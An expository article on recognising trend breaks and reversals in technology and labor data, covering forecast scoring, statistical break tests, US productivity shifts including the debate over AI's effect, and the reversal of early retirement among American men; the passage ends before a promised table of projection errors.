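# Detecting When Long-Running Technology and Labor Trends Are About to Reverse

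## What counts as a reversal, and what counts as predicting one

Measures of technology and work often move in one direction for decades and then reverse. American men retired at ever younger ages for about a century, until the 1980s. Factory employment in the United States grew for generations before it shrank. Economists, engineers and statisticians have long tried to predict such reversals, or at least to recognise them quickly. To judge how well they have done, we first need to define a reversal and decide when a prediction of one counts as right.

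A *trend* is the lasting direction and rate of change of a measured series, such as the number of people in factory jobs. A *trend break* is a lasting change in that direction or rate. A *reversal* is a trend break in which growth becomes decline or decline becomes growth. Slowdowns and speed-ups are also trend breaks, but the series keeps its direction.

### One series, six futures

An invented series, say the yearly output of some machine, starts at 100 and grows 5 percent a year, reaching 163 after ten years and 265 after twenty. The table shows what could happen next. The series in the S-curve row also starts at 100 and grows 5 percent in its first year, but its growth keeps slowing after that, and it reaches only 236 by year 20.

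| What happens | Year 21 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues at 5 percent | 279 | 432 | 704 | Curves upward, ever steeper | Straight line |
| Reversal: shrinks 3 percent a year | 257 | 196 | 144 | Peak, then a decline | Straight up, then straight down |
| Slowdown: grows 2 percent a year | 271 | 323 | 394 | Kink, then a gentler climb | Kink, then a flatter straight line |
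| Speed-up: grows 8 percent a year | 287 | 573 | 1,237 | Climbs much faster | Kink, then a steeper straight line |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 600 | 245 | 323 | 407 | Steepens until year 27, then flattens | Bends towards flat from the start |
| Passing shock: drops a fifth below trend, recovers by year 25 | 223 | 432 | 704 | Dip, then the old curve | Notch, then the old line |

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400, and anything that grows by a constant percentage makes a straight line. The unbroken series adds 5 units in its first year and about 34 in its fortieth, which looks like a speed-up on an ordinary chart although the trend never changed. The series that slowed to 2 percent growth adds 5 units in year 21 and nearly 8 in year 40, so it also curves upward on an ordinary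 chart, and a reader who sees only those later years could miss that it ever slowed. On a logarithmic chart, the line clearly bends where growth slowed.

An *S-curve*, or logistic curve, is growth that starts nearly exponentially, then slows and levels off at a *ceiling*. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes the spread of new technologies this way, with one number for the early growth rate and another for the capacity that limits growth. The *inflection point* is when the yearly increase is largest. In the example, it comes in year 27, at a level of 300, when the series adds almost 9 units a year. By then, its yearly growth rate has fallen from 5 percent to about 3 percent.

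In year 30 the S-curve and the slowdown both stand at 323. The S-curve will never pass 600, while the slowed series passes it around year 61 and keeps rising. Their earlier paths differ, but ordinary noise in real data can hide a difference of that size. Fitting a logistic curve always produces a ceiling, and *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) warns that the result may be "spurious certainty". Its example is a new product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If the wider public behaves differently, sales to enthusiasts can't show where the curve will bend or stop.

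In year 21, the passing shock looks worse than the true reversal, at 223 against 257. The series then grows about 11 percent a year for four years and rejoins its old line. A recession usually looks like this on a chart that covers decades. A series that drops by a fifth and then resumes its 5 percent growth from the lower level is harder to classify. It never catches up, and by year 40 it stands at 563 instead of 704. But it is growing in the same direction and at the same rate as before the drop, so by the definition above its trend has not broken.

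Many famous predictions of a "reversal" were predictions of a slowdown. People who announced the end of progress in computer chips meant that chips would improve more slowly, not that they would get worse. Predictions of a plateau in artificial intelligence are similar. A common measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. A plateau would mean that the time horizon grows slowly or stays the same, and hardly anyone predicts that it will shrink.

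Some of the confusion arises because a growth rate is itself a series. When growth drops from 5 percent to 2, the growth rate falls while the level keeps rising, so a headline about a fall can be true of the growth rate but not of the level. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates American recessions, separates the two. Its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession by whether economic activity is rising or falling. It notes that unemployment sometimes rises while activity is still growing, but more slowly than usual. This happened in 2007, when the unemployment rate rose from 4.4 percent in May to 5.0 percent by the December peak in activity.

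### Anticipating a break and detecting one

A *reversal call* is a dated public statement that a trend is about to break or has just broken. An analyst can detect a break that has already happened by waiting for enough data, but a forecaster needs some idea of what will cause a break to anticipate it. The *recognition lag* is the time between a trend break and the point at which the evidence shows it clearly.

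The NBER committee announced the last six peaks in American economic activity 4 to 12 months after they happened, and the last six troughs 8 to 21 months after. It waits on purpose, to let statistical agencies revise their figures and to remove any doubt. This is close to the best case, because a standing committee follows half a dozen monthly series. Analysts of a yearly series with a modest slowdown will probably wait much longer, even if they use statistical break tests, which check whether a change in growth is too large to be noise.

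When growth slows, a trend may be about to reverse, or it may keep growing at a lower rate. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of COVID-19 under lockdown to Spanish case counts up to 29 March 2020. Although growth was already slowing, the fit gave only a 26 percent chance that active cases would peak under the measures then in force. In the other 74 percent of cases, growth slowed and then continued at the lower rate. Active cases did peak, around 18 April. Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the forecast was not exactly wrong, but nobody could have predicted the peak from the curve alone. Even when the researchers used error-free simulated data, the possible outcomes varied widely. Trends in work and technology move far more slowly than an epidemic, and the 26 percent figure does not apply to them, but the same ambiguity does.

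Detection can also fail. The Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm, signals that a recession has begun when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. It gave that signal in the summer of 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* pointed out that output had grown at rates of 1.4 and 2.8 percent in the first two quarters of that year, and that the rule rests on a pattern in a small sample, with no theory behind it. Sahm did not believe a recession had started, and none had.

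### Keeping score

A prediction of a reversal can be scored only if it names the series, the direction of the change and a window of dates. "Growth can't go on like this" can't be scored because it gives no dates. Official warning systems use a window of dates. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, treat an indicator that crosses a threshold as a warning of a crisis within 24 months, and set the threshold to balance false signals against missed crises.

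Once a call has all three parts, there are four possible outcomes. A *hit* is a call followed by the break it named. A *miss* is a break that nobody called. A *false alarm* is a call after which the trend continued. A *correct silence* is a stretch with no call and no break, which people tend to forget to count because it isn't newsworthy.

The oldest well-known scorecard of this type is for tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) describes how John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts in the spring of 1884. He forecast a tornado 100 times, with 28 hits and 72 false alarms. He missed 23 tornadoes and correctly forecast no tornado 2,680 times, so he was right 96.6 percent of the time. Within two months, a critic, G. K. Gilbert, pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2 percent of the time. Finley still had skill, because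 a tornado followed 28 percent of his warnings, while tornadoes occurred on fewer than 2 percent of all the occasions. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen stopped the forecasts in 1887 because he believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes.

The yield curve, the best-known warning sign in economics, makes a good modern comparison. Long-term government bonds normally pay more interest than short-term ones. When they pay less, the yield curve has inverted, and in the United States a recession has usually followed. The version that compares ten-year and two-year bonds inverted in July 2022. Earlier inversions had come 11 to 23 months before a recession, so, as BMO's *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024) worked out, this one pointed to a recession starting by June 2024 at the latest, which was a false alarm. For the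 version that uses three-month bills, BMO counts seven hits since 1957, false alarms in 1966 and 2022, and misses in 1957 and 1960, a success rate of 7 out of 11, or 64 percent. That rate leaves out the times when the curve correctly gave no warning. It also leaves out the 2020 recession, which did follow an inversion, on the sensible ground that bond traders had not foreseen the pandemic.

After a false alarm, analysts can usually find a variable that would have prevented it. Chinn's *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (2026) showed that a model built on yields up to 2018 caught every ordinary American recession since 1960 and then wrongly signalled one for 2024. A few weeks later, Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) reported that the alarm disappears once the model includes the debt service ratio, the share of income spent on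 debt payments. This fix is better than most because other researchers had pointed to the same variable in 2020, before the failure. Even so, a forecaster in 2022 would have had to choose between the two models without knowing which would be right.

### Base rates

How much a warning is worth depends on the *base rate*, which is how often the event happens in a set of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. Deciding which cases are comparable is often the hardest part. Suppose that trends of some kind break in 4 percent of years, and that a warning sign appears before 80 percent of the breaks but also in 20 percent of the years when no break is coming. When the sign appears, the chance of a break is about 14 percent.

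In 1,000 such years there are 40 breaks, and the sign appears before 32 of them. It also appears in 192 of the 960 quiet years. A break therefore follows 32 of the 224 warnings, or about 14 percent, even though the sign appears before 80 percent of breaks.

The sign is still useful, because a warning raises the chance of a break from 4 percent to 14, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1. If the sign appeared before every break, the 14 percent would rise only to 17. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the sign appeared in 3.3 percent of quiet years instead of 20, half of all warnings would be correct. Warnings are also much more likely to be correct when the event is common. Liberty Street Economics' *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025) counts twelve American recessions since the Second World War, one every 64 months on average, so one begins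 in roughly 19 percent of years. If a sign appeared before 80 percent of recessions and in 20 percent of other years, about 48 percent of its warnings would be correct.

Now add a forecaster who predicts a break every year.

| | Finley's tornado forecasts | The warning sign | A break predicted every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| Misses | 23 | 8 | 0 |
| False alarms | 72 | 192 | 960 |
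| Correct silences | 2,680 | 768 | 0 |
| Share of warnings that were right | 28% | 14% | 4% |
| Base rate | 1.8% | 4% | 4% |
| Peirce's score | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0 |

The perpetual forecaster, who warns of a break every year, never misses one. If breaks come at random in 4 percent of years, this person has a 64 percent chance of being right at least once within 25 years and an 87 percent chance within 50. But the warnings come true exactly as often as breaks occur, so they carry no information. The last row shows the share of events that had a warning minus the share of non-events that had one, a measure that the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed in 1884 in reply to Finley. Someone who always warns scores zero because both shares are 100 percent.

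A forecast of a quantity, such as the price of solar panels in ten years, is likewise judged by whether it beats a *naive forecast*, which follows a simple mechanical rule such as extending the last decade's trend. Researchers who do not want to wait ten years use a *hindcast*, a forecast made using only data from before some past date, and compare it with what happened afterward.

After a disaster, the public looks for whoever predicted it. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes to see how this affects forecasters' reputations. Their ideal forecaster, who used everything knowable in advance, had an average error of 0.64. An "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the same forecasts had an average error of 2.51. But on only the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. *Preventing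 the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive to predict disasters, since nobody checks the forecast unless the disaster happens, and then the forecaster becomes famous.

There is some evidence of this outside simulations. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that a correct call of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They found support in two laboratory experiments and in three years of professionals' quarterly interest-rate and inflation forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, from Warwick Business School, describes the professionals known for a big win against the consensus as "the worst at forecasting" over the long term. Three years is a short record, and findings about interest rates may not carry over to trends such as retirement age. Lerch and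 colleagues recommend a remedy that does not depend on this result, which is to sort by forecast instead of by outcome, collecting every occasion on which somebody called a turn and counting how often one followed. For a famous forecaster, this means finding the earlier calls, which newspapers seldom reprint.

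## US productivity growth: testing whether a trend has broken

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, and its growth is the main source of rising living standards over the long run. The US trend has broken three times since the Second World War, and each time economists took years to agree that it had. Each break slowed or sped up productivity growth but did not reverse it.

According to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), productivity grew 2.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1972 and 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1996. It then grew 2.9 percent a year for about a decade, and 1.6 percent a year for the fifteen years through 2022. Output per hour doubles in 24 years at 2.9 percent growth and in 47 years at 1.5 percent.

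Even differences that large are hard to see in the quarterly figures, which jump around too much. Kahn and Rich found in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006) that annualized quarterly growth had been above 5 percent or below zero 43 percent of the time since 1947. Productivity growth also tends to drop in recessions and surge when recoveries begin, so a few good years may only mean that a recession has ended.

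The 1973 slowdown went unrecognized for many years. Policymakers kept overestimating how fast the economy could grow and set interest rates too low, which contributed to the double-digit inflation that followed. By 1979 the economist Edward Denison had published a book trying to explain the slowdown.

By 1997 some people believed that productivity growth had sped up in the mid-1990s, but few of them relied on the productivity figures, which many economists distrusted. Robert Gordon, a leading skeptic, argued in 2000 that about half of the speed-up came from the business cycle and that much of the rest was confined to the computer industry. Kahn and Rich date general acceptance of the speed-up to the 2001 recession, when productivity growth stayed fairly strong although the economy was shrinking. Federal Reserve officials had acted earlier, holding off raising interest rates during the 1990s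 because they believed that technology was letting the economy grow faster without inflation.

The slowdown of the mid-2000s took longer to recognize. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich wrote that trend growth was still nearly 3 percent, when by current estimates it had already dropped. As late as September 2011, they published a post reaffirming the slowdown. Official forecasters have since come to treat the slow rate as normal. According to FXStreet's *A bolder blend* (2025), the Congressional Budget Office expected productivity growth to settle at 1.5 percent a year by 2030.

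### Testing a date chosen in advance

Suppose a researcher suspects that the trend broke in a particular year, for reasons that have nothing to do with the productivity figures. The oil shock of 1973 would be such a reason. The economist Gregory Chow published a test for this situation in 1960. The researcher fits the data once with a single average growth rate, and again with separate averages before and after the chosen date. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is bigger than noise would normally produce:

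F = [(S₀ − S₁) / k] ÷ [S₁ / (n − m)]

S₀ is the sum of squared errors with one average, and S₁ is the sum with two. n is the number of observations, k is the number of quantities that may change at the break, and m is the total number of quantities the researcher estimates. With one average on each side of the break, k is 1 and m is 2.

In forty years of invented data, growth averages 3 percent in the first twenty years and 2 percent in the last twenty, and individual years typically differ from their period's average by 1.5 percentage points. The sum of squared deviations is 85.5 with a separate average for each period (S₁) and 95.5 with a single average (S₀), so F is 10 divided by 2.25, or 4.44. With forty observations and no break, F would exceed 4.10 only 5 percent of the time, so the researcher would report a break.

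### Searching for the date

In practice, researchers usually pick the break date by looking at the chart. A researcher who sees the line flatten around 1973 and then tests for a break in that year has in effect compared every possible date and kept the best one, so the chance of a false positive is higher than the usual 5 percent. In a long series with no break, testing every date in the middle 70 percent of the data and keeping the highest F-statistic will produce a result that passes the ordinary threshold about 40 percent of the time.

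Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that researchers search openly for the break date and report the largest F, now called the sup-F statistic. Nobody knew how large it had to be until Donald Andrews worked out the thresholds in 1993. For a change in a single average, the 5 percent threshold is 8.68, compared with 3.84 for a date fixed in advance in a long series. If the researcher with forty years of data had found the date by searching, an F of 4.44 would fall well short of the threshold.

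The search has to leave out dates close to either end, because an average of two or three observations is mostly noise. *Structural Breaks*, a set of 2012 lectures by the econometrician Bruce Hansen, recommends leaving out the first and last 15 percent of the data. The quarterly productivity record runs from 1947 to 2026, so 15 percent is nearly twelve years, and the search cannot consider breaks after about the end of 2014. Andrews published a separate test in 2003 for breaks in the last few observations. It compares the latest forecast errors with those in every earlier stretch of the same length, so the last three years stand out only if they are more unusual than most other three-year stretches.

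Even the corrected thresholds can mislead. Hansen ran the search on a model of American GDP growth from 1960 to 2011, in which seven quantities could change. The statistic was 27, just above the 1 percent threshold of 26.72, which suggests a break. He then used a bootstrap to check how often chance alone would produce a statistic that large. He generated artificial series that were as noisy as the real data but had no break, and ran the same search on each. The statistic reached 27 in 10.6 percent of them, so the evidence for a break was weak. Hansen warns that in small samples the search finds far too many breaks.

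### Several breaks, and when they happened

A series with a slowdown, a speed-up and another slowdown needs a method that can find several breaks. Trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical, since there are more than five million ways to place three breaks in 318 quarters of productivity data. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron found a shortcut that uses the segments between breaks, of which only about 50,000 are possible. A computer calculates the error for each segment once, then finds the set of segments that covers the whole series with the lowest total error. To choose the number of breaks, the researcher can add them one at a time and test whether each improves the fit by more than noise would, or use an information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra break.

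Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied these methods to monthly productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. He found strong evidence of a break sometime between 1992 and 1996, and weaker evidence of breaks in the 1960s and early 1980s. Break dates for this one sector may differ from those for the whole economy, but his results do support the speed-up of the 1990s. Economists generally came to accept that speed-up in 2001, the year he published the paper.

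Other researchers have reanalyzed his data with different settings. *US Labor Productivity*, a manual page for the statistics package strucchange, puts the best single break in December 1981 and the best pair in July 1965 and April 1991. The famous 1973 slowdown appears only when the program has to find five breaks. On an information criterion, a model with no breaks scores best, just ahead of a model with one. A researcher could reasonably report anything from no breaks to three from the same 650 months of data, depending on the method.

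Estimates of a break's date are less precise than most people would guess. In the simplest case, a shift in an average, the 90 percent confidence interval that Bai derived in 1997 extends on each side of the estimated date by:

7.7 × (noise ÷ size of shift)²

With yearly noise of 1.5 points and a shift of 1 point, the interval for the break date extends 17 years either way. For a shift of 1.4 points, the size of the 1973 slowdown, it still extends almost 9 years either way. More data will not narrow the interval much, because only the years around the break help to locate it. Another thirty years of slow growth can make it certain that a slowdown happened without showing whether it began in 1969 or 1973.

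Bai's interval may also be too narrow when the break is small. Hansen's lecture dates the doubtful break in GDP growth to late 1980, with a Bai interval from 1979 to 1982. An alternative method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller gives an interval from 1981 to 2011, which doesn't contain the estimated date.

### Watching for a break as the data arrive

The tests described so far look back over a finished series. Someone who wants to catch a break early has to check each new figure as it comes out. Rerunning an ordinary test every month doesn't work, because each rerun is another chance for a false alarm, and over a long enough time one is certain. Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White showed in 1996 how to monitor a series without this problem, and Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues developed further versions in *Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models* (2005).

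The analyst uses a period in which the trend was stable to predict each new observation, and keeps a running total of the prediction errors, called a cumulative sum. Suppose growth has averaged 1.5 percent and the next four years bring 2.9, 1.0, 3.1 and 2.4. The errors are +1.4, −0.5, +1.6 and +0.9, so the total goes to 1.4, 0.9, 2.5 and 3.4. The errors tend to cancel out unless the trend has broken, in which case they accumulate in one direction. The test signals a break when the total crosses a boundary that widens over time, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent however long the monitoring lasts.

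The strucchange page monitors Hansen's productivity series for a break, using 1964 to 1979 as the stable period. Monitoring starts in January 1980, and the alarm comes in August 1998 with one version of the boundary and in May 2000 with another. If the break came between 1992 and 1996, as Hansen estimated, the alarms were two to eight years late. An analyst at the time would also have had to use unrevised figures.

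### Why detection takes so long

Most of this delay has nothing to do with the choice of method. After T years, the average of the new growth rates has a standard error (the typical error that noise causes in an average) of the yearly noise divided by the square root of T. Analysts usually want the change to be at least two standard errors. Solving for T gives:

T = (2 × noise ÷ size of shift)²

With yearly noise of 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point shift takes T = (2 × 1.5 / 1)² = 9 years. The cumulative sum gives the same answer, because after nine years the shift has added 9 points to the total, twice the 4.5 points that noise typically adds or subtracts. A half-point shift would take 36 years to detect. The 1.4-point speed-up of the 1990s would take a little under 5 years, which is about how long economists took to accept it.

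The nine-year figure generously assumes that the analyst knows the old average exactly and knows when the break happened, that growth jumps to its new rate at once, and that the noise in one year is unrelated to the noise in the next. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Years to detect a 1-point shift |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| The analyst estimates the old average from 24 years of data | 14 |
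| Each year's noise partly carries over (a correlation of 0.3) | 17 |
| The analyst wants an 80 percent chance of detection, not 50 | 18 |
| The analyst has to search for the date | about 20 |

Publishing figures more often doesn't by itself reveal a break sooner. Kahn and Rich put the noise in quarterly growth at nearly 4 points, so by the formula a 1-point shift takes (2 × 4 / 1)² = 64 quarters, or 16 years, to detect. Breaks are easier to detect in a series with less noise or a bigger shift. Men's retirement ages move more smoothly, and economists noticed their reversal within a decade. The AI benchmarks that analysts now test for breaks change far more in a year than productivity does.

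### The regime-switching model

Kahn and Rich tried to detect a change in the trend sooner by also looking at hourly pay and consumer spending per hour of work, both adjusted for inflation. Economic theory links these two series to productivity in the long run. All three should follow the same trend, but each has its own noise, so together they show the trend more clearly than productivity does alone. The model also uses total hours worked to separate the business cycle from the trend.

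They assumed that the trend is always in one of two states, or regimes, and occasionally switches between them. The growth rates estimated from the data were 2.9 percent a year in the high state and 1.3 percent in the low one. The model gives the probability that the economy is in the high state at a given time.

A simplified calculation shows why the extra series matter. Suppose the high-growth state has an initial probability of 5 percent, and growth is then exactly 2.9 percent every year. If yearly noise is 1.5 percentage points, each year multiplies the odds of the high-growth state by about 1.8, and the two states become equally likely after more than five years. If the other series cut the effective noise to 1 point, each year multiplies the odds by 3.6, and the states become equally likely after a little over two years.

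Kahn and Rich tested the model on the data available each August from 1993 on, except 1996. With the August 1997 data, the model showed no speed-up. A year later the probability of high growth had clearly risen, and by August 1999 it nearly matched the one they calculated with hindsight. They now date the break to 1997, so the recognition lag would have been about two years, compared with about four for the economics profession. The Cleveland Fed found similar timing for the slowdown that began in 2005, with a clear signal in 2006 and near certainty in 2007.

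This is good evidence, but it somewhat overstates how well the model would have worked at the time. Kahn and Rich used only old data in each test, but they designed the model after the 1990s, when it was clear that growth had returned to about its pre-1973 rate. That history suits a model with two fixed growth rates. An analyst in 1996 would have had less reason to choose such a model, and it may do worse if growth next shifts to a rate the economy has not had before. The Cleveland Fed also reports several early signs of a break that proved false, mostly around turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession.

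### How revisions change the answer

Statistical agencies revise productivity figures for years, and the revisions can be as large as the shifts analysts are looking for. From mid-2005, weak pay growth raised the model's probability that the economy had switched to the low state. Then the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised pay growth upward, and by November 2006 that probability had fallen below 5 percent. Kahn and Rich described the episode as a brief "false alarm". But the same model now dates the slowdown to 2005, so the revision had removed a correct warning.

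The September 2024 revisions had the opposite effect. With August 2024 data, the model still classified the economy as low-growth. After the government revised its national accounts going back to 2018, the probability of high growth jumped to 41 percent in the November data. The revision raised annual growth since 2019 by only 0.21 percentage points for productivity, but by 0.28 for consumer spending per hour and 0.35 for hourly pay. The Cleveland Fed suspects that the spending and pay revisions did more to change the result. Adding series to the model reduces the effect of noise in any one of them, but also adds more figures that can later be revised.

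### Forecasting after a suspected break

A forecaster can't wait nine years before making the next forecast. If the trend has broken, averaging only the last few years gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. A longer average reduces the noise but adds bias, because it includes data from before the break. Hansen's lecture summarizes work by Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann, who showed that the best choice usually includes all the data since the break and some from before it, because a few older observations reduce the noise by more than they add bias.

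The table shows the typical error in estimating the new growth rate after a 1-point shift, assuming yearly noise of 1.5 points, 24 years of older data and a known break date.

| Years since the break | Only new data | All the data | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.01 | 1.01 (all 24 old years) |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.90 (3 old years) |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 (2 old years) |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.48 (1 old year) |

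For the first two years after a real break, a forecaster who ignores it does better than one who discards the old data. By the fourth year the reverse is true, long before a test could confirm the break. From then on, the best mix of old and new data is only slightly better than new data alone, and finding it requires knowing the size of the shift. This fits the advice of Hansen, who sees little gain in the complicated procedures and recommends splitting the sample at the estimated break.

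Because forecasters often miss breaks, Jennifer Castle, Michael Clements and David Hendry recommend methods that recover quickly without testing for one. The simplest is to forecast that next year's growth will equal this year's. This adapts to a break within a year, but it carries over all of this year's noise. With noise of 1.5 points, its typical error is 2.1 points, while forecasting the old average after a 1-point shift gives a typical error of 1.8. The simple method is more accurate only when the shift is larger than the yearly noise, which makes it a poor choice for productivity, though it can work well for smoother series.

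### Has AI raised productivity growth?

Since 2023 American productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s, and economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. According to the latest official figures, published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) on December 8, 2026, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4 percent higher than a year before. It has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947.

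The bureau first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6 percent. Reuters attributed the later change to an upward revision of economic growth (*US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). That revision to a single quarter was larger than the entire shift under debate. The economist Alex Imas had written that AI's benefits were not yet visible in the national figures, but he changed his view in March 2026 after an earlier large upward revision, as he explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

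The argument for a break is that productivity growth has been about a percentage point higher for more than three years. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports San Francisco Fed figures of 2.5 percent a year in the business sector from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022. But investment and heavier use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5, nearly double their earlier contribution, which would explain roughly 0.6 points of the 1-point increase. Some of this investment is in AI data centers, so AI may be raising output per hour through spending on equipment before it makes anyone's work more efficient.

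Economists separate these effects with total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labor and capital together. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applied a regime-switching model to data through the end of 2025. The estimated probability of a high-growth regime was 57 percent using labor productivity and 21 percent using total factor productivity. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used workers and equipment, fell 0.42 percent over the year to mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page.

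The San Francisco Fed's economists are still cautiously optimistic because their model, when run on data ending in 1997, also gave a stronger signal for labor productivity than for total factor productivity, and a boom followed. But this is a single case, and they picked it because a boom followed. The episodes in the mid-1980s and early 1990s that the Cleveland Fed found ambiguous suggest that a boom does not follow every early signal.

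By the detection formula, the record so far is too short to settle whether the trend has broken. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent since the end of 2019, 0.8 points above the previous rate. With yearly noise of 1.5 points, that gap is about 1.4 standard errors after nearly seven years, even if the old average is treated as exact. If growth stays at 2.3 percent, the gap will reach two standard errors in early 2034. An analyst who counts from early 2023 and uses the San Francisco Fed's 1-point gap would reach that threshold in early 2032. The sup-F search on the full record can't test for a break after 2014. A search that starts in 2005 could test dates as late as mid-2023, but it would have only about 22 years of data, including the pandemic.

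The date of the break matters to the dispute about AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a speed-up that began in 2019 or 2020 must have had another cause, at least at first. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by staff economists at the Federal Reserve Board, concludes that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that most of the pickup predates generative AI. This may well be right, but break tests can't confirm it, because the confidence interval for the date of a shift this size is many years wide and easily covers both 2019 and 2023.

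Dating a break precisely would not reveal its cause, so economists also compare industries. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed analysis, found that industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025. AI use accounted for about 19 percent of the differences in growth among industries, but for less than 3 percent of the differences in how much each industry had added to the national speed-up. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported less AI use. The gains were also narrow, as industries that made up about 64 percent of the economy contributed nothing on balance between 2022 and 2025.

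Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, although it found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). The clearest sign of an effect is in the information sector, where the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows productivity growing much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.

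Two economists interviewed in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, read the record differently. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD saw no AI miracle. He said gains in 2024 and 2025 had not come from total factor productivity and labor productivity had slowed in 2026, though he was speaking before the strong third quarter. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, thought AI might have added about half a point in total to the level of productivity since 2019. He expected growth to rise from about 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5. If he is right, that 1-point shift will probably take most of a decade to show up in the figures.

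## Early retirement among American men: a reversal noticed within a decade

In 1900, two out of three American men past 65 had a job. Fewer than half did in 1950, and by 1985 only 16 percent were working or looking for work, according to *Retirement Trends and Policies to Encourage Work Among Older Americans* (Burtless and Quinn, 2000). Burtless and Quinn define the average retirement age as the youngest age at which fewer than half of men are still in the labor force. That age fell from 74 in 1910 to 63 at the end of the century. Men past 70 left work fastest before 1940, men in their late sixties between 1940 and 1970, and men under 65 after 1960, once they could claim Social Security, the public pension, at 62.

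The decline stopped around 1985. Economists usually track it with the participation rate, the share of an age group that has a job or is looking for one. The rates below, in percent, come from *Retirement age declines again in 1990s* (Gendell 2001), which adjusts the later figures to undo the effect of a 1994 change in the official survey.

| Year | Men 55–59 | Men 60–64 | Men 65–69 |
|---|---|---|---|
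| 1975 | 84.4 | 65.5 | 31.7 |
| 1980 | 81.7 | 60.8 | 28.5 |
| 1985 | 79.6 | 55.6 | 24.5 |
| 1990 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 26.0 |
| 1995 | 77.4 | 53.2 | 24.9 |
| 2000 | 77.1 | 54.8 | 27.8 |

Labor force participation among men in their early sixties fell by almost 10 points in the ten years before 1985 and by less than one point in the next fifteen. *Working Longer in the U.S.* (Coile, 2018) reports that participation at ages 65 to 69 rose from 25 percent in 1985, when the decline reversed, to 37 percent in 2016. At ages 60 to 64, the decline paused in 1985 and reversed about ten years later, with participation rising from 53 percent in 1994 to 62 percent in 2016. If the old decline had continued, only about 40 percent of men in their early sixties would have been in the labor force by then. At ages 55 to 59, participation fell from 82 percent in 1980 to 77 percent in the mid-1990s and stayed there.

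Johnson (2002), in *The Puzzle of Later Male Retirement*, a Kansas City Fed study, tested for the break by fitting a line that could bend in 1985 to each age's participation rate from 1965 to 2001, controlling for the unemployment rate and labor force growth. At age 62, participation fell 1.4 points a year until 1985 and was flat afterward. At 65, it fell 1.2 points a year and then also leveled off. Economists had settled on 1985 after seeing the data, which makes an ordinary test too lenient. But the change in slope at 62 is roughly fourteen times its standard error, and the stricter threshold for a date chosen from the data is about three, at least for a shift in an average.

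### The calls, in order

In November 1985 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that labor force participation among men 55 and over would fall from 41.8 percent to 33.1 percent by 1995 (Fullerton 1985, *The 1995 labor force*). The bureau extended past trends, then adjusted them where a comparison of successive generations suggested a different path. Participation had dropped throughout the century among people 65 and over. The decline among those aged 55 to 64 had begun only with the Second World War, but Fullerton saw "no indication that this drop will end soon."

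Twelve years later he assessed the result himself in *Evaluating the 1995 labor force projections* (Fullerton 1997). The last two columns compare the bureau's errors for white men with those of a forecast that assumed no change after 1984.

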